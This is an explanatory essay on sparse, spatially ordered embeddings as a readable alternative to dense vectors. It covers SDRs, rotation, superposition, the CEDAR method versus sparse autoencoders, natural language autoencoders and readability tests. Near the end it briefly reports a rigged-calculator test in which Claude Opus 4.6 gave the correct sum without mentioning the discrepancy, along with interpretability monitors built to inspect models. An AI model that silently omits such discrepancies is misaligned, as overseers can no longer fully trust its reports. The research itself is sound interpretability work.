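# Sparse and spatially ordered embeddings as a readable alternative to dense vectors

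## Embeddings and the proposal to make them sparse and spatially ordered

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item so that similar items get similar lists. The item can be almost anything. AI Engineer's *Embeddings and Representation Learning* gives the examples of tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that a language model reads), documents, images, users and products. Search engines rank documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's, and online shops suggest products whose embeddings fit a customer's. Each position in the list is a dimension, and an item's number at that position is its coordinate.

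Most embeddings are dense, meaning that nearly every dimension is non-zero for every item. They typically have several hundred dimensions, and nobody can say what a given dimension stands for. The proposed alternative is to make embeddings long and mostly zero, give each dimension a meaning that a person can name, and arrange the dimensions on a grid so that neighbours have related meanings.

### Measuring similarity

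Word embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to use this observation is to count how often certain words occur near certain others, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) do with text from Wikipedia in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. Three words and three dimensions are enough to show the method.

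| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is an embedding. To compare two rows, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results, which gives the dot product. For "digital" and "information" it is 1670 × 3325 + 1683 × 3982 + 5 × 5, or about 12.3 million; for "cherry" and "information" it is 40,716. The dot product is high when two items have large values in the same dimensions. It also rises with sheer frequency, since a common word has large counts everywhere, and for that reason the usual measure divides it by the lengths of the two vectors:

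cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

A full set of count vectors has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and most of the entries are zero. Anyone can read such a vector because each dimension is labeled with a word, such as "pie" or "data". The field nevertheless moved to short dense vectors, which programs such as word2vec, released in 2013, learn by predicting which words occur together. Jurafsky and Martin write that dense vectors work better than sparse counts in every language task. They suggest this may be because a program that takes 300 numbers as input has far fewer weights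 to learn than one that takes 50,000. Count vectors also put "car" and "automobile" in unrelated dimensions, so they may fail to capture the similarity between a word that appears near "car" and one that appears near "automobile". However, Jurafsky and Martin note that the dimensions of dense vectors "don't have a clear interpretation".

Proposals to return to long, mostly empty vectors must therefore overcome a poor record, although that record comes from vectors of raw counts, and newer methods learn their sparse dimensions from data. The same worry about performance exists for images. CLIP, a widely used model that gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, supplies the visual part of many systems that handle both text and images. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) call its embeddings dense and opaque, and they dispute what they describe as a common assumption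 that sparsity during training must reduce accuracy.

### Four kinds of code

"Sparse" and "dense" describe two regions of a scale that neuroscientists had mapped before machine learning adopted the words. At one end of the scale, each item has its own unit. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, gives the example of a computer keyboard (leaving out Shift and Control), on which each key stands for one character. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and grant that it is easy to understand and implement. It has two serious limits. N units can represent only N items, and because no two items share a unit, the code doesn't represent a cat as more similar to a dog than to a tractor.

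Dense codes are at the other end, with the whole pattern carrying the meaning. The ASCII standard writes the word "cat" as 24 bits, 011000110110000101110100. No single bit has anything to do with cats, and changing the eighth bit from 1 to 0 makes the string spell "bat". Dense codes are compact, since n bits can form 2ⁿ patterns. Dense embeddings use real numbers instead of bits, so "cat" might begin 0.12, −0.83, 0.40 and continue for several hundred entries. Unlike ASCII, they give similar items similar numbers, but they still spread the meaning over all positions. A researcher's blog entry, *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, says that dense word vectors "take a stand on every single aspect of every single word". If one dimension stood for cuteness, a dense embedding would still have to give "invoice" a cuteness score.

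Sparse codes lie between the two extremes, with only a few non-zero dimensions for any one item. Some have real-valued coordinates, whose size matters. In the Wikipedia counts, "strawberry" has 60 for "pie" and 19 for "sugar", so it has more to do with pie than with sugar. It has 1 for "result" and 0 for "computer", "data" and "aardvark", and the full vector has a far higher share of zeros than these six coordinates. Qin and colleagues train embeddings of this kind.

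The other sparse code, the sparse distributed representation (SDR), is a long binary vector in which a small share of the bits are 1s. Its meaning is spread across those bits. An SDR for "cat" might have 1s at the positions for "furry", "purrs", "has claws" and other features of cats, and 0s at some two thousand positions that do not apply. It records which features are present but not how strongly.

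In Földiák's comparison, sparse codes fall between local and dense codes on most counts. They can represent many more items than a local code, though fewer than a dense one, and what a system learns about one item carries over to others that share active units. They can also represent several items at once, because each code remains recognisable when two are superimposed. Superimposing dense codes produces a mixture with so many active units that it seems to contain items that are not there, which Földiák calls "ghost" items.

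### Active dimensions, sparsity and overlap

An active dimension is one whose coordinate is not zero. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, write n for the length of a sparse distributed representation (SDR) and w for the number of active bits, and define the sparsity as s = w/n, so a lower s means a sparser vector. With their typical values, n = 2048 and w = 40, the sparsity is about 2%. This still allows some 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ different SDRs, so the restriction to 40 active bits does not limit capacity in practice. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, count a real-valued code as sparse when a few large values carry the information and most of the rest are near zero, so one has to choose a cut-off for which values count as active unless the method produces exact zeros.

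The overlap of two SDRs is the number of active bits that they share. Take two short ones, with n = 20 and w = 4:

x = 01000010001000010000
y = 01000010000010010000

Counting from the left, x has 1s at positions 2, 7, 11 and 16, and y has 1s at 2, 7, 13 and 16. They share positions 2, 7 and 16, so their overlap is 3. The overlap is again the dot product, because multiplying two bits gives 1 only where both are 1, and the sum counts those positions. Each vector has length √4 = 2, so the cosine is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. Ahmad and Hawkins count two vectors as a match when their overlap reaches a chosen threshold, so x and y match at a threshold of 3 but not 4.

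Overlap has the same weakness as the raw dot product when vectors differ in their number of active bits. De Sousa Webber (2015), in *Semantic Folding Theory And its Application in Semantic Fingerprinting*, describes comparing a rare word that has few active bits with a frequent word that has many. Even if the frequent word shares every active bit of the rare one, their overlap is small. Giving every item the same number of active bits, w, removes the problem. So does using a measure that corrects for size, such as the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared active bits by the number of bits active in either vector (3/5 for x and y).

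### From a model of memory to a blog post

The name "sparse distributed representation" (SDR) goes back to Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of 1988, a mathematical model of human long-term memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) starts from the idea that distances between concepts in the mind correspond to distances between points in a space of hundreds of dimensions or more. Kanerva used "sparse" to describe the memory, which in his example has a million storage locations scattered among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses. His vectors were long and binary, with about half of their bits on. Jeff Hawkins and his company Numenta made the vectors themselves sparse, on the model of the neocortex, where few neurons are very active at any moment. Numenta's *HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) traces parts of the theory to the 2004 book *On Intelligence*. De Sousa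 Webber then applied SDRs to language in a method called semantic folding, which places the contexts in which words occur on a two-dimensional map. Most recently, Sean Pedersen's undated blog post *Sparse Distributed Representations* applies the idea to the embeddings of present-day neural networks. Pedersen uses Kohonen's self-organizing map to fit a grid of cells to dense embeddings, then switches on the few cells that best match each input.

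Pedersen defines SDRs as "sparse matrices with spatially meaningful dimensions", adding a spatial condition that Numenta's definition lacks. Numenta's forum page, *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, lists many bits, a small percentage of them active, and a meaning for each bit as the requirements, and Ahmad and Hawkins's mathematics does not depend on which bits are adjacent. Keeping "SDR" for the sparse binary vector and naming the layout separately is clearer.

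Pedersen makes six claims for the combination:

- People can read an SDR far more easily than a dense embedding, because it makes a picture in which each region has a meaning.
- An input with a single concept in it, such as a photograph of one cat, activates a tight cluster of cells, while an input with several unrelated concepts activates cells in scattered places.
- An input unlike the training data scatters its active cells more widely still, which provides novelty detection at no extra cost.
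- Random bit flips, or the loss of a good part of the active bits, leave most of the meaning intact.
- Storage is cheap, because a computer need only keep the positions of the active bits, typically 2% of the total.
- Comparison is fast, because it amounts to counting shared positions.

The post's evidence is a few example images. Pedersen trained his map on CLIP embeddings of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. He shows average activation patterns for that collection, the pattern for a picture of a cat driving a car, which combines several concepts, and the pattern for a picture of the Pyramids, which is outside the training data. He reports no measurements, so the post does not show how often single-concept images form clusters, how often novelty detection is wrong, how the map handles added noise, how much storage and time it needs,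 or how it compares with the dense embeddings he began from. His code is public, so others could measure these.

The images are relevant only to the claims about reading, the number of concepts and novelty. One picture of the Pyramids is not enough to estimate how often the method would flag an unfamiliar image or wrongly flag an ordinary one. Several concepts and an unfamiliar input both appear as scatter, and Pedersen gives no boundary between the two, so a busy street scene made up of familiar things might look much like the Pyramids. The claims about noise, storage and speed rest on argument, but the case for them is stronger because Ahmad and Hawkins had already worked out much of the mathematics for SDRs in general.

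### Sparsity and spatial order are separate properties

An embedding can be sparse without being spatially ordered, and vice versa. Word-count vectors are sparse, but their dimensions are usually in alphabetical order, which puts "aardvark" next to "abacus" even though their meanings are unrelated. Conversely, Földiák gives the retina's array of light receptors as an example of a dense code, and De Sousa Webber gives the retina as an example of spatial order, because two neighbouring points probably belong to the same object. De Sousa Webber's method also adds the two properties in separate steps. It first lists the contexts in which each word appears, which already yields a usable sparse vector, and then places those contexts on a map.

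Shuffling the positions in a set of SDRs on a map, in the same way for every item, separates the effects of sparsity from those of spatial order. The shuffle destroys the layout but preserves the number of active bits and the overlap of every pair, so any benefit that remains does not depend on spatial order.

Shuffling the positions leaves storage compact and comparison fast. It also doesn't affect resistance to flipped and lost bits, because the damage depends on how many shared bits remain. Order does help with an error that De Sousa Webber describes and Pedersen does not list, in which an active bit slips to the next position. On a map, the slipped bit lands on a feature with a similar meaning, while in a shuffled vector it lands on an unrelated one. The closest equivalent in Pedersen's method would be a small change in the input that moves the best match to an adjacent cell. Even on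 a map, a plain overlap count treats the slipped bit as lost unless the other vector happens to have that neighbouring bit on.

As stated, Pedersen's two claims about scatter do not hold without a map, because cells need positions to form a cluster. The underlying information may still be available without one. A program could find that a shuffled SDR overlaps strongly with the stored patterns for both "cat" and "car", and conclude that the image contains both. For novelty, Földiák describes a network he published in 1990 in which familiar patterns activate few units and new ones activate larger combinations, so counting the active units gives a signal. Pedersen's method cannot use that signal because it switches on the same number of cells for every input, leaving only their positions to indicate novelty.

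Sparsity and spatial order make an embedding more readable only if its individual dimensions mean something. Sparsity leaves fewer active dimensions to read, and a map may help a person find their way around them. But Földiák warns that a code could assign a random handful of units to each item and be just as sparse as one whose units stand for real features. The active units would then identify the item without showing what it was like.

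## Why the numbers in a dense embedding are hard to read

The dimensions of a dense embedding seldom mean anything individually, for three likely reasons. Training usually doesn't favor any particular set of axes, so the resulting axes are arbitrary. Networks also appear to store more features (properties of an item that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "contains a dog") than they have dimensions. Finally, a dense embedding has a value on every dimension, including the many that are irrelevant to the item. Rotating the whole space can fix arbitrary axes but can't make room for extra features, so how much rotation helps depends on which problem is worse.

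### Training leaves the axes open

Each dimension corresponds to an axis, and an item's coordinate is its position along that axis. Word2vec learns its vectors by raising the dot product of words that occur together and lowering that of random pairs. CLIP does much the same with the cosines between pictures and captions. In both cases the vectors enter the training objective only through these products, and a rotation leaves every product as it was. If R is a rotation matrix, RᵀR is the identity matrix, and for any two vectors a and b

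(Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b

Applying the same rotation to all the picture and caption embeddings of a trained CLIP model would change the numbers in them without changing the training loss or the search results.

Suppose the first dimension of a two-dimensional embedding stands for "animal" and the second for "vehicle". If we rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees, each number mixes both meanings and is harder for a reader to interpret.

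| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| photograph of a cat in a car | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.14, 0.99) |

The dot product of "cat" and "car" is 0 in both columns, and the dot product of "cat" and the photograph is 0.8 in both. But the first coordinate is now (animal − vehicle)/√2 and the second is (animal + vehicle)/√2. The second no longer separates cats from cars, since both have 0.71. In a real embedding, each coordinate can mix hundreds of features in this way. Both columns score equally well on the training objective, and only a tiny share of possible rotations line up with the features, so a training run that starts from random numbers has practically no chance of finding one by luck.

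Word2vec allows even more freedom than this, because it keeps one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts. Multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix M, and all the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose, leaves the dot products between the two sets unchanged. M can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. Stretching or skewing changes the cosines between words, but the training objective doesn't include them.

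The rotation argument fails wherever part of the network treats coordinates one at a time, as activation functions do. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the original vector for "car", (0, 1), unchanged, but it turns the rotated version, (−0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0.71). Undoing the rotation then gives (0.5, 0.5), so the vector for "car" now has a value of 0.5 on the animal axis. Because a rotation before an activation function changes what the network computes, training can come to favour particular axes. The widely used training algorithm Adam may also favour particular axes, since it sets a separate step size for each weight. Designers can also fix the axes themselves, for instance by forbidding negative coordinates.

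Recent studies of neurons, the units whose outputs come from an activation function, fit this account. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each pass raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function. A second model, given a short description of a neuron, could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Some neurons were still polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated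 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still do different jobs at different times. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

Unlike neuron activations, CLIP's final embeddings and the vectors that pass between a language model's layers come from linear steps with no activation function directly after them. The rotation argument therefore applies to them almost in full.

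### More features than dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more than m features must let some of their directions overlap, which is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the network's vector as a weighted sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

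where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the item, wᵢ is the direction that the network uses for it, and the number of features d is larger than m. Anyone who measures h along the direction of one feature also picks up a part of every overlapping feature in the same item. The survey calls this interference.

A simple case is three features represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. An item with only the first feature has readings (dot products with the three directions) of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the feature exactly. An item with the first two features has readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule finds the right features but at half their strength. Rotation cannot give each feature its own axis, because it preserves the angles between directions and axes are at right angles. At most one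 of the three features can lie on an axis.

Two features can even share a single dimension. Let h = f₁ − f₂, with positive values for "dog" and negative values for "invoice". The value of h identifies the feature correctly unless an item is both a picture of a dog and an invoice. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of items, both occur together in 1 item in 10,000. Shi and colleagues report that, as the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both with an error that approaches zero, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. The dimension therefore holds information about both features, but no single name describes it.

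High-dimensional spaces make this kind of packing easy because two random directions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.036 in size (1/√768). With 10 active features of strength 1, interference shifts the reading for an absent feature by about √(10/768), or 0.11, which is easy to tell from a real 1. With 500 active features the shift is about 0.81, and absent features look much like present ones. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active in any one item. The width needed also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues note that a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the shortest list of features that would explain the vector, can work with a width that grows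 roughly in proportion to that number.

Researchers disagree about how closely trained networks resemble these toy models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped publish. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have been the least interpretable. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

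This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for those neurons, but it doesn't rule out superposition in embeddings, because a network can have readable neurons and still store more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all of them write into vectors of 4,096 numbers. That makes nearly 459,000 output directions, which cannot all be perpendicular to one another in 4,096 dimensions. It is reasonable to count the layers together because Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Many neurons may write similar things, so there could be far fewer distinct features than neurons, but there would have to be over a hundred times fewer for each feature to have its own perpendicular direction.

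### A value on every dimension

Dense vectors would be hard to read even if a network had no superposition and all of its axes were named correctly. The CLIP embeddings that researchers commonly study have 768 coordinates, and the dot product sums contributions from all of them, so a reader cannot simply ignore the small ones. In a vector that points in a random direction, the ten largest of 768 coordinates hold only about a tenth of the squared length.

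Sparsity may also help find better axes. Rotating the vectors in the animal and vehicle table leaves their dot products unchanged but changes how many coordinates are non-zero. "Cat" has one non-zero coordinate before the rotation and two after it, and the sum of its absolute coordinates rises from 1 to 1.41. If most items have few features, the rotation that makes the vectors as sparse as possible may well align the axes with the features.

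### How much a rotation can recover

Searches of this kind can test the two explanations. A good rotation should make the dimensions readable if arbitrary axes are the main problem, whereas every rotation should leave many of them mixed if superposition is. Mixed dimensions alone are not evidence for either explanation because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a rotation can produce polysemantic neurons even when all the feature directions are perpendicular.

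The older of the two main approaches is independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, such as the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. It first transforms the data so that all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Rotating the data preserves both properties, so variances and correlations can't determine the axes. The shape of the distributions can, because a sum of many independent features tends towards a bell curve, while a single rare feature has a spike near zero and a long tail. ICA therefore rotates the axes until the distributions along them are as unlike bell curves as possible. This recovers the features, up to their order, sign and scale, if they are independent, there are no more of them than dimensions, and at most one has a bell-shaped distribution.

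In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings and found axes with recognisable meanings. Many of these axes matched across languages, and some matched between text and image models. Arbitrary axes would be unlikely to match this way, which suggests that the readable directions are in the data but training does not align the coordinates with them. However, ICA yields no more axes than the embedding has dimensions, and its rescaling step changes the original dot products.

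Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, avoid that change by using only a rotation. Their method, CEDAR, works on embeddings from an already trained model. It subtracts the average embedding, applies a matrix U, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero, and then reverses the first two steps. Training adjusts U to make the result as close as possible to the original embedding. The formula U = exp(A − Aᵀ), where A is any square matrix, guarantees that U preserves lengths and angles, so training cannot improve the match by stretching some axes and shrinking others. Training begins with all coordinates kept, lowers k gradually to 10, and then draws it at random between 1 and 19 so that the axes don't become tuned to one value of k.

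CEDAR names each axis by comparing it with the CLIP embeddings of a list of words and choosing the closest word. It named coordinate 347 "lure", and the pictures with the highest values on that coordinate show caught fish and anglers with their equipment.

The researchers compared CEDAR with four sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild an embedding from a much wider layer in which only a few units, called latents, are active. These SAEs had 6,144 latents, eight times the 768 dimensions of the CLIP embeddings. For each method, the researchers set values below a cut-off to zero, raised the cut-off until the same share of the variance was unexplained, and counted the coordinates still active. The average counts were as follows.

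| Unexplained variance | CEDAR | BatchTopK SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 27.3 |
| 0.30 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.35 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

CEDAR accounts for three quarters of the variance with 11.5 active coordinates out of 768. In vectors that point in random directions, the same number would account for little more than a tenth. A rotation can therefore recover much of the structure. But BatchTopK, the best SAE, reaches the same error with little more than a third as many active coordinates, and it also does better at the other two error levels.

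The raw count is somewhat unfair to CEDAR, because picking one latent out of 6,144 conveys more information than picking one dimension out of 768. To allow for this, Kubaty and colleagues also report the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the active positions. BatchTopK still leads on that measure, 32.9 to 57.4 at the lowest error and 13.3 to 16.3 at the highest, where CEDAR comes second. The tests also favor CEDAR in one respect, because they use a dozen active coordinates or fewer, and the researchers trained CEDAR to use about 10 but the BatchTopK SAE to use 32.

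They also ran three small user studies. In the first, 23 people saw eight pictures, each with two lists of five concepts, and on the whole preferred CEDAR's lists to those of the Matryoshka SAE. In the second, 22 people chose the relevant concepts for each picture from a mixed set of six, and they chose CEDAR's more often. Both of these studies used embeddings from CoCa, another model for pictures and text. Neither included BatchTopK, the method that did best in the numerical comparison, so they don't show how people would judge it. Participants also judged only the names for a given picture, and did not check whether a dimension means the same thing across many pictures, which is a harder test.

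The third study is more informative about the axes. A text decoder wrote captions for ten pictures from the full dense embeddings, from CEDAR's sparse version, and from a version that kept only the largest of the original coordinates. The 21 participants rated CEDAR's captions almost as highly as those from the full embeddings. The captions from the original coordinates rarely described the picture. The two sparse versions differed only in CEDAR's rotation, so the original axes are a poor choice for these models.

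Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent mixing in modern embeddings comes from badly aligned axes rather than too few dimensions. This seems right for image embeddings of this type, but their stronger suggestion, that nobody needs the wider layer of an SAE, goes beyond the results. The ImageNet collection on which they trained has 1,000 categories, more than the 768 axes that a rotation provides, so CEDAR must describe some categories as combinations of axes. Whether this is a defect depends on what counts as a feature. Describing "husky" with two well-chosen dimensions, for example, works well if a husky is simply a dog that looks like a wolf, but not if "husky" is a feature in its own right and should have its own dimension.

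The same uncertainty weakens the case for superposition. A larger dictionary allows shorter descriptions whether or not CLIP stores thousands of overlapping features, just as a language with the word "husky" doesn't need the phrase "wolf-like sled dog". BatchTopK's shorter descriptions at a given error therefore don't establish that its extra latents correspond to separate features in CLIP. Superposition may also matter more in large language models, which have to represent a wider range of things than photographs contain, and CEDAR's results provide little evidence about those models.

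One practical advantage of a rotation over a wide layer is that it loses no information until someone discards the small coordinates. A search engine could therefore store the full rotated vectors and return exactly the same results as before.

### Translating the whole vector into text

All of this assumes that a reader must interpret an embedding one coordinate at a time. If a program could translate the whole vector into words, the coordinates could stay arbitrary.

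In an early demonstration from privacy research, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) trained a model to guess the passage behind an embedding, then revise the guess over several rounds by comparing its embedding with the original. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. Accuracy fell for longer passages, and adding a little noise to the embeddings made recovery much worse. The method returns only the original text, so it doesn't show which of a document's properties the embedding emphasises or why it lies close to some other document.

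Natural language autoencoders are meant to describe what a vector represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) apply them to activations, the vectors inside a language model as it processes a text. They make two copies of the model. The first receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The first copy receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

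Rewarding good reconstruction alone would not force the two copies to use readable language, so the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of the texts and later penalised the first copy for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions accounted for 30–40% of the variance after training on the summaries and 60–80% at the end. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the share only slightly, so the two copies don't seem to have developed a private code.

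The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

The main weakness of these text descriptions is inaccuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. The description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more often true. When the researchers changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit"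 to "mouse" and fed the resulting change back into the model, the poem changed as intended only about half the time. The method also takes a lot of computation, since describing a single vector means generating a paragraph with a model as large as the one under study.

Even so, this line of work has gained ground on the attempt to name every component. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term programme of decomposing networks into interpretable parts to research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translation into text has advanced far enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey adds that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The change of priorities is some evidence about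 which approach becomes useful sooner for monitoring language models, but weaker evidence about embeddings in a search engine or an image collection.

A named dimension applies to every item on the same scale, so a person can sort a million pictures by it, count those above a threshold, or see which coordinates contributed most to a match. Translating an embedding into a free description cannot fully replace named dimensions for these uses, because descriptions vary from one sample to the next and have no common scale. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fairly point out that a fixed list of features limits what one can express, can have gaps, and still needs someone to interpret each entry.

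They also used such a list to check their own translations. In one test, a rigged calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand. To confirm this, the researchers traced the influence of individual SAE latents on the answer and found some for "ends with 91" that were already active while the model was reading the question.

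## What makes an embedding readable and how that is tested

Calling an embedding readable can mean any of three things. A dimension is readable if the items with the highest values on it share a theme that a person can name. A vector is readable if its few active dimensions describe the item. An explanation is faithful if the concept a person has named is the one the model uses. Most published tests measure only whether dimensions are readable, and an embedding that does well on them can still have unreadable vectors or unfaithful explanations.

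Word counts, for example, have readable dimensions but often unreadable vectors, because a common word such as "information" may occur near thousands of others, too many for a reader to take in. A short vector can also fail by omitting something important, as when the only active dimensions for a photograph of a husky pulling a sled are "outdoors", "daylight" and "snow". Each dimension is easy to understand, but none of them describes the dog.

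*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unfaithful name. In a collection of photographs, one sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent matched the label "sports ball" better than any other. Of the four pictures that activated it most, two clearly showed a tennis ball and one showed no ball, but all four had to do with tennis. The latent is readable, but a person who trusted the name "sports ball" would wrongly expect it to activate on basketballs. Even the name "tennis" would only describe what activates the latent. Testing whether a model uses the latent requires changing its value and seeing whether the output changes.

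### The word intrusion test

The standard test of a dimension comes from research on topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics, each with its own list of probable words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, wanted to know whether people could make sense of these lists. Mayhew (2013) sets out the steps in slides on the paper:

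1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person which one does not belong.

For an embedding, words are ranked by their coordinate on a dimension instead of by probability. If the top words are "trout", "salmon", "cod", "perch" and "herring", almost everyone will spot "invoice" as the intruder. If the top words are "trout", "invoice", "purple", "Tuesday" and "engine", people can only guess which word was added. The intruder has to rank high on another dimension, because a word that ranks low on all of them might stand out just for being rare or misspelled.

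The score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing would give about 1 in 6 (17%). With few judges, a meaningless dimension can score well by luck. If ten people guess, there is about a 1.5% chance that at least five are right, so about 15 out of 1,000 meaningless dimensions would look fairly readable. Averages over many dimensions are therefore more reliable than any single dimension's score.

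Chang and colleagues found that the topic models that best predicted unseen text sometimes had less coherent topics, so readability needs its own test. In their word intrusion test, people see the top words of a topic plus one word that doesn't belong, and try to pick out this intruder. Researchers later applied the test to the dimensions of sparse word embeddings such as NNSE, which uses matrix factorisation, and SPINE, which uses an autoencoder. People found the intruders more often with these embeddings than with dense vectors.

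Latents inside a language model respond to words in context, so single words are a poor sample for testing them. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses passages of 32 tokens instead. Four of the five passages in each test activate the latent and have the activating tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, has random tokens marked, and a random guess would identify it 20% of the time. The four passages activate the latent about equally strongly, so the test can cover weak activations as well as the strongest ones.

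Paulo and Belrose were themselves the human judges for 56 latents from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% when the activations were strongest, so tests that use only the top items probably overstate how readable a dimension is. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents much as the two researchers did (rank correlation 0.85), but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did little better than chance.

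Intrusion tests don't require anyone to name the theme. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage, because a person may recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words. The tests are less useful to someone who wants labelled dimensions to search or sort by.

### Topic coherence

Human judges are slow and expensive. Topic coherence replaces them with a formula, which Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, adapted from words to sentences. They take the n sentences with the highest values on dimension d and average the similarity of every pair:

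coh(d) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(x_p, x_q), summed over all pairs p < q

With n = 10, there are 45 pairs. One of their similarity measures is the negative of the Word Mover's Distance, which is how far the words of one sentence must move in word2vec's space to match the words of the other. Scores closer to zero are better. On picture captions, a dimension for things "laying" on other things scored −2.32. A dimension for parked vehicles, with some errors, scored −2.83. One with no clear theme scored −3.12, the same as random pairs of captions. The averages over all dimensions were as follows.

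| Caption embedding | Ten highest sentences | Ten random active sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | −3.00 | −3.12 |
| Sparse coding applied afterwards, 100 active | −3.08 | −3.11 |
| Sparse coding applied afterwards, 15 active | −2.86 | −3.06 |
| Sparsity during training, 100 active | −3.02 | −3.09 |
| Sparsity during training, 15 active | −2.86 | −3.01 |

Sparsity helps here only when it is strict, and most of the gain is in the highest-ranked sentences. On film dialogue, the gain was even smaller (−1.76 against −1.85) for the better of the two methods with 15 active dimensions, and the other method did slightly worse than the dense embedding.

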